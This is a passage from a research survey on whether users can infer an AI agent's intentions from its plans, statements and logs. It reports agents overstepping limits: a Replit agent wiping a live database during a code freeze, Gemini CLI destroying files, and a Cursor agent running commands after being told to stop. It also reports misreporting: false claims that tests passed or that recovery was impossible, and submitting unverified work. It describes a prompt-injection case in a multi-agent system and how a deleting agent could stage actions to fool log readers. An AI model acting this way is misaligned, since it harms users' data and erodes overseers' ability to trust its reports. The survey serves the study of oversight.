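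A value can also become an instruction when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data elsewhere. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to send the email. On a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never when the agents passed instructions and data separately.

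In the auth.ts task, the harmful value would be the content of an edit. A plan that lets the agent edit any project file also lets it loosen a test. Restricting the plan to edits of auth.ts would prevent that, but would also stop the agent from correcting a test that was wrong.

### Plans that the user misunderstands

Binding enforces the planner's interpretation of a request, even if the user meant something else. For example, the user may know two people called Ana, or "latest invoice" could mean the one with the most recent date or the one that arrived most recently. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a perfect model could not always resolve such ambiguity without asking.

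The user could catch the mistake by reading the plan, but the plans that work best may be hard to read. When Chow and colleagues switched Baya from the structured lists of operations in an early version to complete programs, success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 66.9% to 82.4%. The screen-operating programs that Foerster and colleagues tested averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of each program never ran. The user could instead be asked to approve individual steps, but Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers' concern about user fatigue and warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving everything.

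### What binding does for each premise

Binding helps most with Persistence. An executor that can run only the declared steps cannot drift from them, and if a step fails, the work stops unless the system allows replanning. Binding also makes Sincerity easier to secure, because the plan limits what the agent can do, whatever the model might be disposed to do. But this applies only to the plan that the executor runs. If the agent gives the user a short summary of a long program, the summary is a separate announcement that the executor does not check. Binding also does not protect against a planner that writes a harmful plan, since the executor will carry it out.

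Binding only partly helps with Coverage. If a plan contains no forced push, the agent cannot make one, but a permitted step can still have an unwelcome value or side effect. Binding does not affect Comprehension or Uptake, because the executor runs whether or not anyone has read or understood the plan. A user who has understood a bound plan hardly needs actions that reveal which step is coming, but still needs to see the values that the executor fills in. For the invoice request, these are the address and the attachment.

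## How to model a person who reads text logs

Users need the log to check a bound agent's values, and when an agent is not bound, the log may be the only reliable record of steps it never announced. To judge how well a log reveals intent, a designer needs a model of an observer who reads text. Dragan and Srinivasa modeled an observer who watches a robot arm. Several of their model's assumptions fail for a user who, for example, asks an agent to clear old messages out of a mailbox and then opens the log to see what it is doing.

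### Where the robot model fails

The robot's observer chooses from a short list of known goals, such as two cups. The mail agent might be archiving messages, deleting them, forwarding them to someone, or doing something the user has never considered. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied how people infer goals when the possibilities are this open-ended. In the study, 100 people watched animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks and typed guesses at the word it was spelling. Depending on the puzzle, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

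In the model, the observer first thinks of a few words that the blocks suggest, then drops any that would make the agent's actions wasteful. A tower reading INK suggests PINK. If the agent next puts the T on top of the P, PINK becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the T off again. The version that tracked only two guesses at a time came closest to people's answers, with an overlap of 0.36, where 1 means identical. A version that weighed every possible word scored 0.31. The difference is small, but people and the two-guess version also both tended to stick with a wrong word when the first moves suggested it.

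A log reader may likewise never think of the agent's real goal if the early entries suggest a more ordinary one. The "random agent" hypothesis that Sreedharan and colleagues added to the observer's list can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives archiving and deleting a probability of 0.45 each and "something else" 0.10. The agent then exports the user's contacts. If that action has a probability of 0.001 under either known goal and 0.02 under "something else", the user's belief in "something else" rises to 0.69. Without the extra hypothesis, the user would still be split evenly between archiving and deleting. Even with it, the user learns only that something is odd and still has to work out what.

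The robot model requires a length for every path, because the observer infers the goal from how far the robot goes out of its way. A log has no obvious measure of distance. If distance is the number of tool calls, deleting a whole mailbox with one command looks more efficient than archiving it in ten, and thirty harmless searches look like a long detour. The single-action version of legibility avoids this problem.

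The legibility score gives extra weight to early moments, which assumes that a person is watching from the start and can still respond. Someone who opens the log after the work is finished gets all the evidence at once, so the order matters less than which entries they read. Goyal and colleagues' parameter for inattention weakens all the evidence evenly, but a person who skims misses some entries completely. If one entry out of sixty is decisive and the reader looks at ten at random, they have a one-in-six chance of seeing it.

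*Evidence the agent didn't write.* Unlike a robot's path, a log contains labels that the agent chose, such as folder names, code comments and descriptions. An entry that moves 400 messages to a folder called "Archive" looks harmless even if the agent has set that folder to delete its contents every night.

### Treating a statement as evidence

The smallest change to the robot model is to keep Bayes' rule and treat an announcement as another piece of evidence. The reader considers how likely the agent would be to write those words under each goal:

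odds of archiving = prior odds × P(words | archiving) / P(words | deleting) × P(action | archiving) / P(action | deleting)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user thinks archiving and deleting are equally likely. An archiving agent would write "I will archive the old messages" with probability 0.99. A deleting agent would write it with probability 0.90, perhaps because training has penalized it for proposing deletions. The announcement multiplies the odds of archiving by only 1.1, so the user's belief in archiving rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

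The agent then moves the messages to an archive folder. An agent that intends to archive them would do this with probability 0.90, and one that intends to delete them would do it with probability 0.05. The move multiplies the odds that the agent intends to archive by 18, which raises the reader's belief in that intention to 0.95.

Suppose instead that the speaker is reliable, and a deleting agent would announce archiving with a probability of only 0.01. The announcement alone then raises belief to 0.99. The move still multiplies the odds by 18, but it can raise belief by only about 0.01 more.

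| Evidence so far | Belief in archiving, unreliable speaker | Belief in archiving, reliable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Announcement | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Announcement and move | 0.95 | 0.999 |

In this model, how much an action needs to reveal depends on how far the user can rely on the agent's words. The user also learns much more from a missing announcement than from one that is made. The unreliable archiving agent omits the announcement 1% of the time and the deleting agent omits it 10% of the time, so the user's belief in archiving falls to 0.09 when the announcement is missing.

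The reliability in this formula differs from the rate at which agents contradict themselves. Suppose only one agent in a hundred deletes messages, and 90% of the agents that do say they will archive them instead. Then fewer than 1% of all agents contradict their announcement, about as few as in the poker games. A user who believes the announcement will nearly always be right, but only because deletion is rare, and the announcement would barely help them spot an agent that deletes messages.

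Actions can also become weaker evidence. If a deleting agent expected the user to check the log, it might move the messages to the archive folder first and delete them later. If that made the probability of the move 0.60 instead of 0.05, the unreliable agent's announcement and move together would bring the user's belief that it is archiving to only 0.62.

### Combining words and actions

Researchers have tested models of this kind on people, using puzzles instead of logs. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), a person and a robot try to reach one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. The person gives the robot an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The model infers which gem they want from their actions and the instruction.

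1. For each gem, it plans what the person and robot would do together.
2. It picks out the robot's actions that are worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door.
3. It uses GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to estimate how likely the person would be to request those actions in those words.
4. It multiplies this by the probability of the moves seen so far, then compares the results for the four gems.

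The researchers showed the puzzles to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instruction. Before anyone had moved, those who saw it gave the right gem an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the others. By the end, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92. The instruction therefore mattered most to someone who might want to step in early. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.965 with people's.

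*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that also chooses how the robot should help. Its puzzles include vague requests, such as asking for "the red key" when there are several. The model gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. People given both words and actions averaged 0.67. The researchers designed many of the puzzles so that the actions would clarify the words, so the advantage of combining them may be smaller elsewhere.

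Both models assume that the speaker states part of the real plan. In the mailbox example, they would rule out an agent that announces archiving but deletes instead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) drops this assumption. Its listener also uses Bayes' rule, but allows that the speaker may tell the truth about a fact, lie about it or leave it out. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to assess whether an utterance is likely, given the speaker's belief and goal. Its prompt includes the rule that someone trying to hinder others will probably say something they don't believe. This rule is too crude for a log, because an agent that hides one deletion may describe everything else accurately.

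The two puzzle models also go through every possible goal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge is impractical when there are many. Logs pose another problem because they are text rather than moves on a grid. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) offers one solution, using a language model to translate a written description of a situation into a program from which a Bayesian planner can infer goals. But translating a log this way could carry over the agent's own labels, including a misleading folder name.

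### Learning from people's guesses

A designer could train a model to predict what readers conclude, instead of specifying how likely each action is under each goal. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposed this for robot motion. It noted that tests of legible motion already produce suitable training data, because researchers show people part of a movement and record which goal they guess. SLOT-V's neural network scores each point on the path against one possible goal at a time, adds up the scores for each goal, and converts the totals into probabilities. Because it scores each goal separately, it can handle scenes with more goals than it saw in training.

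The researchers trained the network on scores from four existing formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, rather than on people's guesses. The network imitated them with 88% to 100% accuracy on new movements. This showed that one network could learn several observer models, but not that it could learn how people think. It needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which the researchers considered too many for people to label by hand. A version for logs would replace points on a path with log entries, and each label would probably take longer to collect, since reading part of a log is slower than watching a short clip.

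*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned observer model that infers beliefs as well as goals. The model compares simulated pedestrians' long-term habits with their recent trips to 24 places. If a pedestrian stops going to a favourite place, the model may infer that they think it is closed. A researcher can then edit the inferred belief and see how the predicted destination changes.

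Someone reading a log has to consider what the agent believes, because an agent might delete messages in the mistaken belief that a backup exists. But this model assumes that each pedestrian heads for one of a fixed set of destinations by a nearly shortest route, and it was trained on the simulator's record of what each pedestrian believed. No such record exists for a language-model agent. Using the agent's statements as labels would assume they are sincere, which is what the reader is trying to judge.

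### A language model as the reader

Language models can already read logs, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one as a stand-in reader to measure how much of a session a report conveys. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested whether such models can infer a goal from a list of actions without examples or special training. They gave four models standard planning problems, which averaged about 14 candidate goals each, and 10% to 100% of the actions. Each model scored every goal and returned those with the top score. They compared the models with a conventional program that counts landmarks, which are required actions.

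| Recognizer | True goal included, 10% of actions | Goals returned, 10% of actions | True goal included, all actions | Goals returned, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 1.3 | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 96.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 44.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 24.5% | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS's apparent lead on sparse evidence comes largely from returning so many goals. Picking 4.9 goals at random from 14.5 would include the right one about a third of the time. The landmark program returned far fewer goals, and a much larger share of them were right. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing more actions. Qwen often returned no answer.

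Averages also hide some overconfident answers. GPT-4o once chose a single goal when several fitted equally well. Another time, GPT-5.4 narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, then chose a wrong one. The models also attended less to goals in the middle of the list, and their explanations sometimes contradicted their scores. GPT-4o once wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. The models had to give their scores before their explanations, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest that reversing the order might help.

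These weaknesses matter for simulating a reader who skims, because showing the model only the entries that a person is likely to read would put it in the conditions where it does worst. A person skimming a log knows that they have skipped some entries, but the prompt did not mention that actions might be missing. Some models treated the gaps as errors, and Qwen sometimes responded that the whole sequence was impossible.

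A more accurate model is not necessarily a better stand-in for human readers, because a designer needs to know where people will go wrong. The block-stacking study found that people cling to early guesses. A model that favours the first goal on a list makes a different mistake, which would make a log seem clear or confusing for reasons that don't apply to people. In the gem puzzles, answers from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, had a correlation of only 0.10 with people's answers.

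*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's when it chose what a robot should communicate (0.82) and judged a robot's behaviour (0.83). But language models tended to rate behaviour as more desirable than people did. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's in a third study, which compared judgements of robots with judgements of humans.

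Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 whether a person would find a robot's behaviour legible, predictable or as expected. The model did well on plain descriptions but became unreliable when the researchers added details that should not have changed its answers. One of their illustrations shows a robot wearing a label, "Not a Legible robot", in print too small for the observer to read. Agents' logs contain a lot of text that a person would skip, so a model standing in for that person could easily be swayed by words the person would not read.

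These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Designers would have to repeat the comparison with people for any model they wanted to use.

### A shared vocabulary for log entries

A less ambitious approach is to label log entries consistently, so that researchers can count and compare what agents do. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a vocabulary for this, built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, retrieving and executing, divided into 46 narrower types and 120 specific ones. Two people who independently labelled 20 new descriptions agreed well on the broad actions (0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and fairly well on the narrower types (0.72). Real logs are messier than these descriptions, which also came from papers.

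An automated tool applies the labels to each turn of a log. In one run, SWE-agent was trying to fix a bug in the web framework Django. It wrote that it had applied its changes and that testing them would be prudent. It then noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted anyway. The researchers call this pattern "submit anyway, without verifying". In a sample of 32 runs, an agent acknowledged such a limit and then submitted in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. These numbers are too small to show that the pattern predicts failure, and Gao and colleagues say the specific labels need further validation before they are used for diagnosis.

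The labels in the Django example are all based on sentences the agent wrote. An agent that skipped the test without mentioning it would not produce the same pattern. This problem also affects comparisons between agents. HyperAgent and SWE-agent both fix software bugs, but reasoning accounted for 24% of HyperAgent's labels and 16% of SWE-agent's. Some of that difference may come from how much reasoning each system writes down. Labelling statements and tool calls separately would show which patterns depend on the agent's statements.

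A vocabulary of action types describes the log but does not predict what a reader will conclude from it. A learned observer that makes this prediction would probably need fewer examples if it started from a few dozen action types instead of raw text. The types would have to separate actions that users react to differently, such as repairing code and loosening a test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's six types did not separate these two.

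### Testing the models against each other

No single model has replaced Dragan and Srinivasa's, and none of these studies tested whether its model predicts what people conclude from a coding agent's log. A method from robotics could test this. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022), by the researchers behind SLOT-V, compared ten scoring formulas for robot motion. The researchers prepared one set of movements that none of the formulas had generated, stopped each movement partway and asked people to guess the goal. They could then measure how well each formula's scores matched the share of people who guessed correctly, and reuse the same answers for any new formula. Testing each pair of formulas separately would have taken 45 experiments.

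The same method would work for logs. Researchers could cut real logs off at several points, ask people what the agent is trying to do, and compare their answers with each model's predictions. Each model would also need its own test.

| Approach | What it predicts | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with statements | How far an announcement or action shifts a reader's belief | Tell readers different things about the agent's past honesty, and check whether actions affect them more when they trust it less |
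| Learned observer | The share of readers who will guess each goal | Compare its predictions with people's guesses on tasks absent from its training data |
| Language model as reader | The answer a person would give | Check whether it gives people's wrong answers as well as their right ones |
| Shared vocabulary | Which patterns of actions precede a failure | Label new logs without knowing the outcome, and check whether the patterns recur |

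The most useful logs for these tests would show an agent whose words and actions point to different goals. Suppose the mail agent says it will archive the messages, then permanently deletes one. Assume that an archiving agent would delete a message with probability 0.01, and a deleting agent with probability 0.90. A reader who considers the agent a reliable speaker should then be undecided, assigning a probability of 0.52 to archiving. A reader who considers it unreliable should be almost certain that it is deleting, and assign archiving a probability of 0.01. If real readers of both kinds reacted the same way, the model would be wrong about how people weigh an agent's words.

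## What people take from a plan or log they are shown

A statement of intent can warn a user only if the user reads and understands it before the agent acts, which is the Uptake premise. Researchers studying how people read agents' plans and logs have mostly asked whether a plan or result was right, not what the agent would do next. Someone who misses a faulty step may not have understood what the agent intends, or may have understood the step and wrongly expected it to work. These studies are therefore indirect evidence about Uptake.

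### Trust in flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out step by step. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both and some neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

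The two groups that could not edit saw identical plans, so their answers are the easiest to compare. On average, 87% of the people in these groups trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones. Newer models probably write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, but this result concerns whether people recognize a flawed plan.

One task was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted it. The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as misplaced, but without human help the agent still paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted that plan were often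 right about the outcome.

A sound plan could also give false reassurance. In these two groups, 81% trusted the faultless plan for a trip to Japan. The agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of attempts succeeded when nobody could intervene.

Letting people edit plans did not make them better judges. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan on average but made all three sound plans worse. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. Participants judged 76% of plans correctly when they only read them, and 69% when they could first have the model rewrite part of the plan. Rewriting also slightly raised their trust in the planner, though neither difference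 was statistically significant. These participants did better than those in the larger study, perhaps because they could check every move against the puzzle's rules without knowing how software would interpret the plan.

### Approval without understanding

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment of HULA, a programming system that needs an engineer to approve its plan before it writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated. They may have studied every plan and found 82% of them good, or approved most of them without reading. Separate approval rates for good and bad plans would help to distinguish these possibilities. An approval is evidence of a good plan only if reviewers approve good plans more often than bad ones.

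Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed them, limited their review time or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

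Skimming a plan can be sensible if the user checks the result and mistakes are easy to undo. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Users most need to understand a plan in advance when mistakes are hard to undo.

People face a similar problem when an agent asks permission for a single action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners understood agents mainly through visible evidence such as outputs, file changes, logs and reasoning text. They were less sure how agents made decisions or used data. When an agent asked for permission, they considered the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. To judge whether an action fits the task, a user needs some idea of what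 the agent is trying to do, which the request may not explain.

Practitioners also checked agents more or less closely depending on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

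### Requirements that people voice before and after the work

Even a reader who doesn't study a plan closely may notice something they forgot to ask for. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among 24 spreadsheet users. Each did one task with an agent that started work immediately and another with an agent that had a plan mode. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a film from a large table. In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps.

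The researchers recorded what prompted each new requirement:

| When the user voiced the requirement | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to the agent's question | 37% | 1% |
| On seeing the plan | 7% | Not applicable |
| On seeing the edits | 10% | 35% |

Users voiced about 6.5 new requirements per task with either agent. Seeing the plan therefore prompted roughly one new requirement every two tasks, while the agent's questions prompted more than two per task. The questions came first, so users may have already stated most of the requirements that the plan would otherwise have prompted.

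Kumar and colleagues report when users voiced their requirements, but not which kinds of requirements they voiced at each stage. They give an invented example of a user who removes an unwanted debt-payment category from a budget plan, then asks for a chart of spending. The plans left out low-level details, so users probably had to see the spreadsheet before they could object to a formula or a layout.

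Only 10 of the 24 users changed the first plan they saw, and two edited its text directly, although 14 spoke favourably about being able to. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without plan mode, which mostly led people to state their requirements earlier rather than to state more of them. In a spreadsheet this saves some rework, but if the agent is about to do something irreversible, an objection may be useful only if it comes early.

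### Errors that people miss in a log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and displays a trace that combines a record of its actions with screenshots and its own commentary.

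In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and found the trace repetitive and hard to return to. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart according to the trace, and the participant believed this, but the agent had added only two.

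For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between formats, so these differences may partly reflect task difficulty.

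When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One thought they "could follow a similar process as it did". These participants may well have understood what the agent was trying to do, but they treated a sensible approach as evidence that it had carried out each step correctly.

### Whether better presentation would help

The third study tested whether clearer plans and logs would help people, using an interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace. When they recognized a wrong answer, they did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.64.

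The published breakdown implies that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The confidence result is uncertain because the study was so small, and its 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

One possible reason is that the list of requirements relied on the agent's own account, and displaying an inaccurate account more clearly can make it more convincing. If the agent wrongly wrote that it had met a requirement, the researchers marked that requirement as complete with a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these prominent marks may have raised confidence.

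Waypoint, the system that Felder and colleagues built after their interviews, applies the same idea to plans. It highlights the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, the agent's main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and the tests each phase must pass. Reviewers can comment on any part. Sixteen developers used Waypoint to plan a feature for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, and used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another feature.

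With Waypoint, developers made more requests about what the software should do (15, compared with 7) and about tests or evidence (20, compared with 6). Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes, compared with 8. Developers' average rating of their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes was higher, at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38.

The developers then answered three questions from memory, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two tools. Yet 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, and developers' willingness to authorize the work also rose. The quiz could easily have missed a real improvement in understanding, because it was short and two of its questions were about the existing code.

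Chen and colleagues found that participants judged 88% of plans correctly with explanations and 76% without them. This is the strongest result in favour of explanations, but the researchers wrote the explanations and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. To write such explanations itself, an agent would have to reliably detect when its plan was wrong, and it would then do better to fix the plan.

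How a plan or log is presented therefore makes some difference. Waypoint seems to have shifted developers' attention from the wording of the plan to the software's behaviour, and other designs, such as approval screens organised by consequence, may have a larger effect. But neither interface measurably improved people's understanding or their ability to catch errors, and both made people more confident. A designer who measured only satisfaction or readiness to approve would have considered both successful.

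### When a plan replaces inspection

Felder and colleagues also mention that developers sometimes treat a plan as a proxy for the agent's work and put less effort into reviewing code. This finding comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at their own company, and report the habit in five, who assumed that agents keep to their plans. One of them said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between.

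The interviews are good evidence that some experienced developers work this way, but they don't show how common it is or how much less code these developers read. The developer who just looked at the plan also said that what mattered in the end was what the agent had done. Another participant read and approved every line of code. Developers rarely watched agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the developers assigned small, quick tasks. Similarly, one practitioner in the Waypoint interviews barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before", but used the plan to decide which parts were worth inspecting.

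Agents depart from plans too often for people to rely on them safely. After the Waypoint study, the researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision and traced 51 commitments that developers had added during review. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 commitments from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. Better review may not explain the difference, since Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence that it has met each testable criterion.

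At the developer's request, one agent ended an ordinary plan with a step to compare the finished work with every requirement, but it never made the comparison. Another agent left out the planned changes to the web and mobile apps, yet passed all the researchers' tests of the requested behaviour. A developer who relied on the plan and those test results would have missed the omission, and a final report might not have mentioned it.

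A plan is most useful when it prompts the user to tell the agent something before work begins. One developer reviewing a plan for a recoverable "trash" folder asked for a 30-day limit and a display of the days remaining, and the agent built both. A user can notice a gap like this without understanding the rest of the plan. But a plan does harm when the user treats it as a record of the work and doesn't check whether the agent departed from it. In the auth.ts task, a user who read a plan to "fix the code and run the tests again" might think to forbid changes to the tests. The user would still have to check which files the agent edited to know whether it had obeyed.

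## Incidents in which an agent's statements misled its user

Several people who lost files or databases because of an agent have published accounts of what happened. These accounts show what the user believed at each stage, which a session log cannot show. Cases in which the agent misled its user have to be separated from cases in which it only disobeyed, because press reports often treat any disobedience as a lie. An agent that deletes a database against orders has disobeyed, but it has misled its user only if it also said something false.

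An agent's statements can mislead in four ways:

| What was wrong with the statement | Premise that fails | Clearest incident |
|---|---|---|
| It was untrue when the agent made it | Sincerity | Cursor, December 2025, on thin evidence |
| The agent later departed from it without saying so | Persistence | None of those below |
| The action had an effect it did not describe | Coverage | Gemini CLI, July 2025 |
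| It was a false report of work already done | None directly | Replit, July 2025 |

The five premises concern what an agent says before it acts, so a false report afterward doesn't contradict any of them. Such a report can still do harm, because the user often has to rely on it to decide what to do next.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent from Google. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that he asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. According to LatestLY, the agent sounded confident to Gupta.

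The agent then issued the commands it had described. The first one failed, so there was no new folder, but the agent carried on as if there were. On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder renames the file instead if the folder doesn't exist. Suppose the files were a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and the new folder was to be called "project":

1. The agent moves a.txt to "project". Windows finds no such folder and renames a.txt to "project".
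2. The agent moves b.txt to "project". This file takes the same name and replaces the first one.
3. The agent moves c.txt to "project", which replaces the second. One file is left, with the contents of c.txt.

Gupta lost every file except the last in this way. The commands matched the announcement so closely that the session would probably score 0 on Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure of divergence from a plan. Nothing suggests that the agent was disposed to do anything else, and Gupta had understood the proposal. The Coverage premise failed because the announcement did not indicate that the moves could destroy files. A longer announcement would have helped only if the agent had also found out that the folder was missing, and Gupta blames the lack of any check after the first command.

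When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to retrieve the files from that folder, which had never existed, and then wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically".

### A recovery that the agent called impossible

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it in July 2025. He had declared a freeze on changes, and a file of directions for the agent read, "No more changes without explicit permission," according to Analytics India Magazine. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database. Tom's Hardware reported that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

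The published accounts do not show the agent announcing this command, so the deletion counts as disobeying an instruction. The agent misled Lemkin in its reports. In a thread quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he wrote that the agent had claimed its unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) had passed. He discovered the problem only when a later batch of processing failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

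The other false report was about recovery. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent answered that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, according to LatestLY. Lemkin repeated this publicly as "No ability to rollback", and Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that nobody could reverse the deletion. But documentation quoted by The Stack listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Lemkin eventually tried a rollback, and it worked. According to the AI Incident Database entry *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze*, the false claim delayed recovery.

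Lemkin called this a lie, but an agent with no accurate information about the feature could have given the same answer, and Fortune mentions both possibilities. The error is unusual because the agent admitted to more damage than it had done, whereas the reports in *AgentSWE* that conflicted with the record all claimed completion. An admission can therefore mislead too, and a user may be less inclined to check one. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

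Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Software enforces the separation, as it does the bound plans described earlier, so it works whether or not the agent's statements are true.

### An instruction acknowledged and then ignored

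The best candidate for a statement that was untrue when the agent made it involves Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) recounts a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. If the acknowledgement meant that the agent would stop, the failure was one of Sincerity, because no new information had arrived to explain the change.

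This is weak evidence, though, because Crane was summarizing someone else's experience and did not quote the agent. The agent may have said only "Understood", which would commit it to less than "I will not run anything". In addition to the user's instruction, Cursor's Plan Mode was supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approved its plan. Crane reports that a Cursor employee blamed a bug in the enforcement of that mode.

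No incident here clearly shows an agent stating a plan, changing its mind during the work and not telling the user. Such cases need not be rare, since agents in the large collections of session data abandoned many of their stated steps. News reports usually start from the damage, and a reporter would need both the original plan and the full log to find an unannounced change.

### Deletions without an announcement

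Published accounts of four other well-known cases include no announcement by the agent that the user could have relied on. Three of the agents ran on Claude models, and the fourth was OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

| Incident | What the user asked for | What the agent did | What it wrote afterwards |
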